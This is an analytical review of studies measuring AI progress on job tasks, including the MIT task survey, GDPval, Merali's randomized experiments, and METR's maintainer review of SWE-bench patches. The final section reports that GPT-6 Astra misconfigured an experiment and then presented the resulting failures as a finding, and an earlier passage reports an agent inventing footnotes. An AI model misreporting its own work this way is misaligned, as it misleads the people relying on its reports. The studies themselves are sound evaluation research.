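| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | 0.06 | 0.19 |
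| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Success clearly fell as tasks got longer in 11 of the 22 families, and the slope was indistinguishable from zero in the other 11. In the March version, Mertens and colleagues concluded that the relation between task length and success does not carry over from one domain to another. A forecaster could not assume, for example, that success declines with length in healthcare as it does in personal care. If models succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, a slope of −0.39 implies 56% success on ten-hour tasks, while −0.06 implies 64%.

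The July data make this conclusion less certain for the job families. The steepest significant slope was −0.93 in March but is −0.39 with more data, which suggests that part of the early variation was noise. Based on the published standard errors, if all 22 families had the same slope of about −0.19, chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in nine. The slopes may still differ, because the estimates for small families are very imprecise. The slope for legal work, for example, could be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.5. But the job families differ much more clearly from METR's software tasks than from each other.

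Average success rates differ more reliably across job families than the slopes do. A gap in success rates can't show that AI is advancing faster in some occupations than in others, although Murray interprets the gap between legal work and repair work this way in *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school. When Mertens and colleagues compared older and newer models on the same tasks, success rates had risen by similar amounts in all but a few job families. METR's comparison of benchmarks also gives stronger evidence for different levels of performance than for different rates of improvement.

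Job families with long tasks also tend to have low success rates. Part of the pooled slope may therefore reflect differences between jobs, such as engineer and office clerk, rather than the effect of task length within each job. When Mertens and colleagues compared tasks only within the same occupation, the slope shrank to −0.17. With the same yearly gain of 0.41, that slope would give a doubling time of only 1.5 months, even though the models would be no better than before.

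### Larger models and newer models

Companies can improve their models by making them larger or by training them better. Mertens and colleagues compared models above 100 billion parameters with smaller ones, and models released in 2025 with older ones. Their fitted curves give the following differences in success rates.

| Task time for a person | Lead of larger models | Lead of newer models |
|---|---|---|
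| 10 minutes | 10 points | 8 points |
| 100 minutes | 8 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 6 points | 9 points |

Larger models' advantage over smaller ones shrinks as tasks get longer, while newer models' advantage over older ones hardly changes. Both patterns remained when the researchers accounted for size and release date together, although the newer models' advantage became smaller. The researchers suggest that long tasks may require additional training in how to combine many small steps, which size alone does not provide.

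There are two reasons to be careful with this explanation. AI companies often keep the size of their models secret, so the researchers sorted some of them by estimated size. The 700-word limit may also have held back the larger models more on long tasks, where a detailed answer would be most useful. Still, given this pattern, a scaling law that uses model size as its input and is fitted to short tasks would predict too large a gain on long ones.

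### Why the curve is flatter than METR's

METR's slope of −1.08 is four times as steep as the pooled slope for job tasks. METR's shortest tasks seem to explain little of this difference. Some take people only seconds, and models almost always complete them, while O*NET has no tasks that short. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data and refitted the curve, the slope only changed to −0.99.

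Pooling different models and occupations doesn't explain the gap either. Adjusting for differences between models gave a slope of −0.25, and comparing tasks within the same occupation gave an even flatter one.

Random errors in the task times would have to be implausibly large, but there may well be systematic ones. Nearly all the workers estimated the time after reading the AI answers, which may have influenced their estimates. An appendix gives almost the same slope, −0.262, for times reported before grading. That check is hard to rely on because the appendix counts all 60,845 gradings in it, while according to the methods section only 0.6% of the data came from workers who gave the time first.

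It is also unclear what the times refer to. A week may be realistic for designing a leadership programme, but the worker graded only a description of the programme in 700 words or less. *Rising Tides*, a blog post criticising the March version, argues that a week is much too long for that task. A layperson drafted the post with AI help, so its judgment has little authority, but anyone can see the problem by comparing the published task with its time.

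Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit, if anything, works against their result, because it would hurt performance most on long tasks and so make the curve steeper. They add that 84% of the answers had fewer than 600 words. This is convincing for the models' answers, but the instructions for writing the instances also required that a good answer fit on three pages. An instance can therefore nominally take a week of human work without containing a week of steps that depend on one another. In METR's long software tasks, an agent has to carry out such steps, and a mistake on the first day can ruin the result.

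The true slope could be steeper than the grades show. *Rising Tides* suggests that workers may have become tired or more generous when they judged long tasks. In the example above, with 60% success on one-hour tasks, they would have had to pass 53% of the answers on ten-hour tasks when only 34% deserved it. The study can't rule out even a bias this large. It had five answers per instance and 60,845 gradings in total, so very few answers can have been graded twice, and nobody knows how often two workers would have agreed. Purely random grading is a less plausible cause, because about three quarters of the verdicts would have to be unrelated to the quality of the answer.

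The workers' attention and the order of the answers seem to have had little effect on the slope. Workers who passed every attention check produced the same slope as those who failed one. The slope was −0.36 early in the survey, when the order of the answers was not random, and a flatter −0.24 after the researchers began to randomize it.

Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may be a more important explanation. METR's tasks mostly have a definite solution, such as finding a bug, whereas many job tasks have several acceptable answers. They did not test this directly, but the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was −0.29, close to that for managers, so the subject of software cannot be what makes METR's curve steep. That leaves the form of the work and how it is scored. Researchers could separate these two effects by asking experienced programmers to grade agents' work on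 METR's tasks on the same nine-point scale.

### How far the rising-tide claim reaches

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) presented the study as evidence that crashing waves are "the exception, not the rule". The MIT researchers, not METR, described METR's results as a crashing wave, so they partly created the view that the announcement claims to overturn. The two groups also tested different kinds of work, so a flat curve for written job tasks does not refute a steep one for software.

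For the tasks in the sample, the evidence of gradual change is good. Separate estimates for each quarter stayed close to the steady trend, and success rose at every task length. Mertens and colleagues point out that if AI improves at all text-based tasks at once, workers can't protect themselves for long by moving to the ones it currently does worst. A steady rise can also be very disruptive if it is fast.

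But the sample could hardly have revealed a crashing wave, which starts with tasks that models almost always fail. In mid-2024, at the start of the period, frontier models already succeeded on 44% to 67% of tasks across nearly the full range of lengths. The task selection had excluded most of the work on which they might have scored close to zero, such as editing files, using other software or dealing with people over several conversations, so the survey would miss a sudden improvement in that kind of work.

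The instances also supplied the kind of context that was missing when Ho considered automating his email, so an employer can infer less from a 60% success rate. Mertens told Murray that readers should not take the success rates as the share of tasks that AI can or should automate today.

*Rising Tides* objects that a legal brief or engineering calculation of merely sufficient quality is not ready for use if someone has to verify it independently. The objection is fair for such work, but it applies to only a small part of the successes. About a tenth of all answers got exactly a 7, while half were at least as good as an average worker's. A more serious limitation for high-stakes work is that the graders read the answers but did not use them. A worker could have given a 9 to a contract clause with a flaw that would show up only in court.

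The blog post also notes that the instructions for choosing the tasks told GPT-4 to consider technology expected within the next 12 to 24 months. This affects which tasks entered the sample but can't have inflated the grades, because existing models wrote the answers. The grades could be biased downward, because participants on Prolific, which markets itself to AI developers, may have guessed that AI had written the answers and judged them more strictly.

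### GDPval

GDPval, a set of job tasks that OpenAI published in 2025, covers some of the work that the MIT survey leaves out. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in nine industries, far fewer occupations than in the MIT survey, but the models have to produce the files a client would receive. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, these files include documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets, and OpenAI developed the tasks with professionals who averaged 14 years of experience.

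One task is for the sound technician of a touring band. The model has to produce a one-page PDF stage plan for five musicians, with icons for every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker, and numbered lists of the inputs and outputs. In the MIT survey, a model could only have described such a plan in words.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark came out, while AI's economic effects remained muted. It concludes that GDPval falls short as an early indicator of automation because its tasks are too clean and self-contained. Muted effects alone are weak evidence that the benchmark falls short, since firms can take years to adopt a technology that already works.

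The essay's small experiment is more informative about the difference between a benchmark task and a real one. Its author gave AI agents three tasks from his own work:

- Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the original.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, it still had so many small errors that the author preferred to start again.
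- ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of an article into a publishing site but invented the footnotes.

He chose tasks he expected to be difficult and spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each, and stronger models have since replaced the ones he used. But he judged the results by whether he would use them himself, a standard closer to automation without edits than benchmark parity is.

Newer GDPval scores no longer show whether models match experienced workers. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives models web access and a command line for the tasks, then compares their results in pairs without revealing which model produced which. It calculates Elo ratings from these comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means a model should win about 64% of comparisons.

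In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of these three could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5, released in July, had 1730 points. Opus 5.5 came out two months later, and its 136-point lead implies that it would win about 69% of comparisons between the two.

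These ratings show which model does better work, but not whether the work is good enough to use. If every model improved by the same amount, the differences between their ratings would stay the same. The scale also depends on a reference model, currently DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points, and changes between versions. In June 2026, an earlier version of the ranking gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 1890, which is higher than the current leader's score. Combining scores from both versions into one trend would wrongly suggest that AI had become worse at office work.

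Even within one version of a benchmark, measured progress on job tasks can depend on how long a model keeps working. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA v2. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for two Claude models. But Astra did better than Sol on two other tests of office work. It scored 69% on automating business workflows, compared with Sol's 60%. On a test of reasoning about professional documents, it met every criterion in 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for Sol.

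## Randomized experiments with professionals

GDPval and the MIT survey grade what a model produces on its own. But many people use AI as an assistant, and a forecast for their jobs requires an estimate of how much faster or better they work with a newer model than with an older one. Merali ran two randomized experiments to measure this, one with translators in 2024 and one with consultants, data analysts and managers in 2025.

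### Random assignment to a model

Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 language models or, in the control group, no AI. Random assignment makes the groups about equally skilled, so a difference in their results comes from the model or from chance. A survey of workers can't easily separate a model's effect from a worker's skill, because skilled people may choose better models and would be fast with any of them. Participants practised with their model before the real tasks. They were paid a fixed fee, which rewarded speed, and a bonus if experienced professionals graded their work highly, which discouraged carelessness.

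More participants would not fix every weakness of this design. Random assignment makes the people comparable, but the models still differ in many ways. A newer model usually has both more training compute and better training methods. A scaling law fitted to 13 models also has only 13 data points, however many people use each model.

### Translators

The 300 translators in Merali's first experiment worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each did one task without AI to measure their skill, then five more either with an assigned model or alone, for 1,800 tasks in all. The texts included summaries of economics papers, a parliamentary question and a passage of fiction, and each took about ten minutes to translate. Translators earned $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for each task that three graders scored at least 6 out of 7 on average.

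Translators without AI took 601 seconds per task on average, and those with any of the models took 414, or 31% less. Among the AI users, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 12.3% less time, based on a straight line fitted to the times in seconds. When Merali fitted the logarithm of the time instead, which reduces the influence of very slow tasks, the reduction was about 9%.

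Quality also improved. Grades rose by 0.25 points per tenfold increase in compute, and earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 16.1%.

The gains went mostly to slower translators. Merali divided the participants at the median time for the first, unaided task. For every tenfold increase in compute, the slower half saved 21.1% of their time (about 90 seconds) and the faster half saved 4.9% (about 21 seconds). The percentages are in the same ratio as the seconds, so Merali seems to have divided both savings by the same average time. Dividing each saving by that group's own average time would lower the slower half's percentage and narrow the gap.

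The main result on time has a reported p-value of 0.001, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce an effect this large. The result is probably less certain than that, because each translator contributed five tasks with the same model and the published tables list no adjustment for the similarity of one person's results. The largest model also used just over a hundred times as much compute as the smallest, so a forecast that extends the line by another factor of a thousand goes well beyond the data.

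### Consultants, analysts and managers

For the second experiment, Merali recruited over 500 people, mainly through Prolific. Participants needed at least a year of experience and a salary above $40,000, and about 90% of applicants failed the screening. The nine tasks took about 26 minutes on average. An acceptable submission earned $15, and a grade of at least 5 out of 7 doubled the payment.

Completion time, the simplest measure, was about 143 seconds shorter for people with a model than for the control group, which took almost 27 minutes. Merali could not distinguish this 9% saving from zero. But his headline measure, earnings per minute before bonuses, rose by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24.

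These results are compatible because an average of earnings per minute depends heavily on the fastest people. Suppose one person takes 10 minutes for a $15 task and another takes 40. With AI, the first takes 5 minutes and the second takes 45. Their average time is still 25 minutes, but their average earnings rise by 78%, from $0.94 to $1.67 a minute.

The 81% gain also depends on the baseline. The $0.69 baseline comes from a regression that adjusts for the task, and it appears to describe one reference task rather than the whole control group. Without the adjustment, the control group earned $0.98 a minute and AI users earned $1.47, a gain of 50%. Merali's projection that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in a decade uses the 81% figure.

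### Release date and training compute

Merali tested whether newer models save more time by regressing the logarithm of the time taken on the model's release date. Each year of progress was associated with about 8% less time (p ≈ 0.04). At that rate, the time a person needs would halve in roughly eight years, whereas time horizons double in months.

Even the 8% may be too high. Merali included the control group in this calculation and treated working without AI as using a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The fitted line therefore mixes the benefit of having any AI with the benefit of having a newer one. Suppose that every model cut task time by 9%, that the models were released at even intervals between mid-2023 and mid-2025, and that a third of the participants had no AI, roughly as in the experiment. The same method would give a saving of about 4% a year, even though the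 models had not improved.

Merali left out the control group when he used training compute as the input. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% less to about 6% more (p ≈ 0.31). The estimates were time savings for analysts and managers and increases for consultants, but none of the three was statistically distinguishable from zero.

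This weak result matters because Merali chose the relation between compute and productivity as the main test when registering an experiment on white-collar tasks in May 2025. The plan included 16 models and 250 people in five professions, including solicitors and software engineers. The published paper has fewer models and professions but twice as many people, and cites the same registration number as the translation paper.

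The evidence for how much of the yearly gain comes from compute is weaker still. Merali multiplied the compute effect by the growth in compute, about sixfold a year, and got a saving of 4.8% a year. He subtracted this from the total yearly saving of 8.3% and attributed the remaining 3.5% to better algorithms. But the estimate of the total includes the control group and the estimate of the compute effect does not, so part of the 3.5% may be the benefit of having any AI. The interval for the compute effect is also so wide that compute could explain anywhere from none to all of the yearly gain.

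The published figures also vary slightly. The abstract attributes 56% of the gain to compute and 44% to algorithms, while the discussion gives 58% and 42%, which is what the calculation yields. Merali describes the compute effect as either a 6% or a 6.3% reduction in time. The fitted coefficient corresponds to 5.9% less time per task, or 6.3% more tasks per hour.

The 9% saving for translators is well within the interval for the second experiment. The two experiments therefore provide no evidence that time savings scale differently in translation and office work, but they are too imprecise to show that the savings scale at the same rate.

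### Tasks that require outside tools

Four of the nine tasks were agentic. In one, managers had to plan improvements for a software company and draw a Gantt chart, a timeline of the project's steps. Merali recommended a spreadsheet template for the chart. In another, analysts had to extract figures from a long International Monetary Fund report and calculate the correlation between inflation and growth. The non-agentic tasks involved only analysis and writing, such as choosing one of three steel suppliers from a short description of each.

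A year of model progress was associated with 10.7% less time on non-agentic tasks and 4.8% less on agentic ones, though the agentic effect was not distinguishable from zero. This does not establish that the two rates differ, because the published standard errors imply that chance would produce a gap this large about 40% of the time. The gap also nearly disappeared (10.5% and 9.6%) when Merali adjusted for participants' backgrounds, abilities and familiarity with AI. When he measured progress by compute instead of by year, the estimated saving was slightly larger on agentic tasks, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero.

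Comparing people who had any AI with the control group gives better evidence that agentic and non-agentic tasks differ. Including bonuses, AI users earned $1.58 a minute more than the control group on non-agentic tasks, but only $0.34 more on agentic tasks (p = 0.043 for the difference). This comparison still relies on earnings per minute, which is sensitive to the fastest people.

The set-up may explain much of this gap. Participants had only a text chat, so a model could suggest what to put in the Gantt chart, but the participant had to open the spreadsheet and fill it in. A better model does not speed up that manual work. The experiment measures how much written advice helps with such tasks. Agents that operate files and software directly, which people have since begun using, may help far more.

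### Grades with and without a person

For the non-agentic tasks, Merali compared people alone, people with AI and models alone. People alone received an average grade of 3.5 out of 7, and people with AI received 4.3. He collected 109 answers from 11 models working alone and had experts grade them by the same standard. These grades rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6.

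Assisted work was graded near 4.3 whichever model people used. Weak models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and people improved on their drafts. Strong models scored 5 to 6 alone, but people who used them submitted worse work than the models could produce unaided.

The same experiment therefore gives very different scaling laws, depending on the outcome, the input and the people included.

| Outcome | Input | People included | Change | p-value |
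|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken, all tasks | One year of progress | AI users and control group | 8% less | about 0.04 |
| Time taken, all tasks | Ten times the compute | AI users | 6% less | about 0.31 |
| Grade, non-agentic tasks | One year of progress | AI users and control group | 0.38 points higher | below 0.01 |
| Grade, non-agentic tasks | Ten times the compute | AI users | 0.03 points lower | about 0.85 |
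| Grade, non-agentic tasks | Ten times the compute | None (models alone) | 0.51 points higher | below 0.01 |

The yearly rise of 0.38 points is consistent with the flat grades among AI users. People without AI received lower grades, and counting them as users of a very old model raises the slope of the trend line.

"Flat" is also only approximate. The 95% interval for the change in assisted quality per tenfold increase in compute runs from −0.33 to +0.27 points, which just includes the translators' gain of 0.25. Assisted quality could therefore be rising slowly in both kinds of work. There is stronger evidence for the contrast with the models' own grades, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

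### Why better models might not produce better assisted work

Besides people stopping once the work is good enough, Merali suggests that they can improve only drafts slightly better than their own, and that their changes to a far better draft lower its quality towards their own level.

Stopping early can't fully explain the results. A participant who wanted to do as little as possible could have given the whole task to one of the strongest models, submitted its answer unchanged, and probably earned the bonus within minutes. An average grade of 4.3 means many participants with these models missed a bonus as large as their basic fee.

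People may instead have misjudged how good the AI model was. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which such a misjudgment changes people's effort and therefore the quality of the joint work. For example, a participant who learned to distrust chatbots in 2023 might rewrite an excellent answer from a 2025 model. Radiologists have shown similar distrust. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

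Professionals can also leave a model's good advice out of their final answers. A later revision of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomized study in which physicians could consult OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about clinical cases. Access to the model improved their answers modestly, but they still did worse than leading models alone. In the chats, the model had made many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out. Including all of its recommendations would have raised their scores above the model's own, so the physicians had useful knowledge to add even to a strong model's work.

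Problems can start earlier, in how people use the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes an experiment in which 1,298 people assessed ten medical scenarios using one of three models or, in the control group, any source they chose. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Neither tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted this failure. The participants were not professionals, so the gap may be larger than among consultants working in their own field.

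Merali's experiment can't show which explanation is right. To test them, researchers could tell some participants the average grade of their model's unedited answers. If those participants then submitted better work, misjudgment would be the likely cause. Researchers could also compare the best answer in each chat with the final submission, as they did for the physicians.

The forecast depends on which explanation is right. If people misjudge models, training or experience could quickly bring assisted work up to the quality of the model's own, without any new model. If people can't recognize work much better than their own, further progress would mainly benefit employers who let a model do the task alone. When those employers stopped having people revise the output, quality on tasks like Merali's could jump from about 4.3 to 6, even if assisted grades had been flat for years.

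### Comparable experiments

Merali found that people did better with AI than alone, but worse than the strongest models. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarized in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, found a similar pattern. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. These averages cover many kinds of task and do not show how the gap changes as models improve.

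*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that did vary the model. Participants answered questions about documents using an assistant that retrieved relevant passages and ran on a model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. They did better with the 70-billion model than with the 3-billion one, but no better than with the 8-billion one. This looks like Merali's plateau, except that people with AI outperformed the AI alone at every model size. Participants could check answers against the source document, which may have helped them correct the model's mistakes without making its good answers worse.

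Evidence from legal work suggests that the quality of AI-assisted work can rise with newer technology. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, upper-level law students completed legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with an AI tool that looks up legal sources, or without AI. Both tools significantly improved work quality, whereas earlier research on GPT-4 had mainly found gains in efficiency. But the GPT-4 results come from separate research, so differences in the students or tasks could explain some of the improvement over GPT-4.

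Who benefits can also depend on task difficulty. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which product managers saved time on the simpler design tasks, while product designers saved time only on the most complex one. A single figure for time saved would hide this difference, as would assuming that less skilled workers gain more, as they did in the translation experiment.

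*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes a trial in which Becker and colleagues at METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers did in their own software projects. The developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools (with an interval from 2% to 39%), yet believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Self-reported time savings are therefore a poor substitute for measured ones.

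METR's 2026 follow-up became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI. If the people who benefit most from AI avoid such experiments, the results will underestimate its effect. Merali compares models with one another among AI users, so that design doesn't need a group without AI. But someone used to a current agent may be just as unwilling to spend half an hour with a chatbot from 2023.

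## Where automatic scores and human judgment disagree

Programs score METR's software tasks, while people graded the work in the studies by Merali and by Mertens and colleagues. The tasks and models also differ between METR's work and these studies, so comparing the results can't show how much difference it makes whether a program or a person does the scoring. Some researchers have instead had people re-score work that a program had already marked, and others have chosen tasks that no program can mark.

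Models usually score lower when people judge their work than when it is scored automatically. As with differences between domains, a forecast depends mainly on whether judgment-scored work lags by a fixed amount or improves more slowly.

### Why the scorer might affect the rate of progress

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each of a model's many attempts at a problem. A program can grade 100,000 attempts cheaply. If an expert spent half an hour on each, grading would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. A company can use another model as the grader, but training then also rewards answers that the grader mistakenly scores highly.

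AI has made large gains on tasks where answers are easy to check. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe how reinforcement learning spread to all the major general-purpose models in 2025. As it spread, the best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and from about 10% to 25% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, so a scaling law based on training compute would have missed much of them.

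Epoch AI looked for a general acceleration in AI progress and found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models have no external tools, and suggests this is because companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of set-up. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated on tasks that are harder to check.

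Rates of progress also differ among tests scored by a program. Bengio and colleagues report gains equivalent to 1.8 log-odds on Humanity's Last Exam and 1.1 on FrontierMath, but only about 0.6 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where scores rose from 75% to 85%. Slow progress on one task scored by human judgment therefore doesn't prove that the scoring method is the cause. Scoring the same work both ways would provide stronger evidence.

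### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, makes such a comparison possible. For each problem, a model writes a patch, a change to the code meant to fix the problem, and a program grades the patch by running tests. According to The Decoder, Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited the results to show their models' progress.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's problems across three projects and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. All but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

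Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test score (standard error 2.7), and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

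The adjustment is uncertain because, with 47 patches, the true human rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. But the gap would still be about 18 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that their writers wanted to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. In its main analysis, METR assumed that this never happened. When the maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one problem. Correcting for this hardly changed the result.

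The evidence about the trend is much weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. The numbers of passing patches imply that the test score rose about 28 points a year, so the acceptance rate rose about 18. With a 24-point gap, acceptance would stay about ten months behind the test score if both rose 28 points a year. At 18 points a year, acceptance would take about 16 months to reach the test score's current level, and the delay would keep growing.

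This apparent slowdown depends heavily on GPT-5. It passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. When METR kept only the models that led the benchmark at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference in trend fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The difference also varied across the three projects. Acceptance rose more slowly than test scores in Sphinx and pytest, but seemingly faster in scikit-learn.

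The two trends look more alike in log-odds than in percentage points. Near the average scores, they are about 1.1 log-odds a year for passing tests and 0.9 for acceptance, compared with 28 and 18 points. But the trends are also close to what would happen if maintainers always accepted the same share of passing patches, about 57% after the adjustment. In that case, the delay would eventually become permanent, because maintainers would still reject 43% of the patches from a model that passed every test. Five models are too few to show which description will hold for later ones.

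The reasons for rejection are somewhat encouraging. Acceptance barely improved between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches that had failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mainly improved the quality. Counting accepted patches misses the earlier progress on tests, just as counting fully correct answers misses a fall in the number of wrong steps.

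Some of the shortfall may also disappear even if the models don't improve. The agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many problems with style and project standards, so it does not treat the shortfall as a basic limit on what the models can do.

METR had already found a similar problem in harder work when its *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scores with manual review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood because of missing tests, poor formatting or low general quality. Reviewers examined four passing patches and found none acceptable. If the true acceptance rate were 50%, all four would still be rejected about 6% of the time, so this result is compatible with the later one.

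The human-written solutions in the earlier study changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample. Larger changes give more chances to break a project's conventions, so the gap between automatic scores and human judgment may widen as tasks get larger. If so, an automatically scored time horizon would increasingly overstate the length of usable work as models improve, even if quality at each task length kept pace. METR has not tested this, and comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of task size because they also differ in their models, reviewers and projects.

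METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, but also that AI tools of the same period slowed down experienced developers, many of whose tasks took about an hour. METR (2025) thought the gap between working and usable code partly explained this discrepancy. An agent that produces working code in minutes saves little time if the developer then has to bring it up to the project's standard.

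### Messy tasks that a program can still score

METR's main evidence that the gap stays fixed comes from its original time-horizon paper. Kwa, West and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, unclear feedback and an environment that changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier half, but their success rose about as fast there as on the less messy half, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

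If the same holds for the rest of the economy, a forecaster only has to add a delay for messiness. But no task in the analysis had more than 8 of the 16 messiness features. METR also says it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. Like the choice of benchmark domains, this could make progress look more uniform than it is.

All the tasks were also scored automatically. According to a passage Witkin quotes from METR's paper, automatic scoring restricts the form of the answer and tends to remove the need for value judgments. The analysis therefore shows that messiness alone need not slow progress, but it doesn't cover tasks whose results no program can score. Lee notes that in real workplaces, the goal may also change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

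### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added judgment-based tasks to METR's assessment of how far AI can automate AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. This resembles real research because a good design has to measure something important, and a program can't easily check whether it does.

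METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America, summarizing an account by MIT Technology Review, also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", but it does not explain what the bar was. Both statements can be true if a design could meet the bar without being good enough for METR to use.

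If so, this is another example of a pass-or-fail count hiding progress. The number of useful designs was zero, so it gives no growth rate, while the verbal grades show improvement over a year. But the grades don't show how fast the improvement was. The step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be large or small, so it can't be compared with the doubling of a time horizon. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

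In the other task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. METR (2026) had used it in September as one of five tests of Claude Opus 5.5. According to Epoch AI, LMCA contains 560 texts that defend a position in fields such as decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, along with 1,461 arguments against them. Domain experts gave the arguments 2,140 ratings. The experts could judge how good an argument was even when nobody agreed on the answer to the underlying question.

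A model also rates the arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. No model can be expected to score 1, because experts disagree with one another. If each rating reflects an argument's true quality plus independent error, and two experts' ratings correlate at *r*, then a perfect judge's ratings would correlate at √*r* with a single expert's. If *r* were 0.5, a typical expert would score 0.5 against a colleague and a perfect judge would score 0.71. A model that scored 0.6 would then be better than a typical expert, although its score might look mediocre.

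The ceiling also complicates forecasts, because models' scores would level off as they approached it even if their judgment kept improving at the same rate. A forecaster who didn't know how much the experts disagreed could mistake this for a slowdown specific to philosophy. The arguments have about one and a half ratings each on average, and many have only one, which leaves less data for estimating that disagreement.

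LMCA also shows that human judgments can become the basis for an automatic score. Experts had to judge every argument once, but a program can now compare any number of model ratings with theirs. In principle, developers could use the same expert ratings to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. Redwood Research has not made the dataset public, but AI companies could pay for similar ones. Models might then improve quickly at judging arguments while remaining poor at producing them, since grading a new argument would still require an expert.

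### Work at a research organization

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on five categories of tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the models by the standards they would apply to an employee, using a rubric for each task that listed the requirements for good work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

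Even these two models could not automate any of the tasks. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand a task over to a model, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. They also warn that a score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automation, because models may meet the easier requirements first.

A model that met each of ten independent requirements 65% of the time would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need to meet each one about 93% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but a few hard ones can still keep a model's work unusable while its average score rises.

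In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program could have confirmed that the experiment ran and that the report included results, but the conclusion was wrong because Astra missed its own error. In the design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style and still produced a graphic cluttered with too much information.

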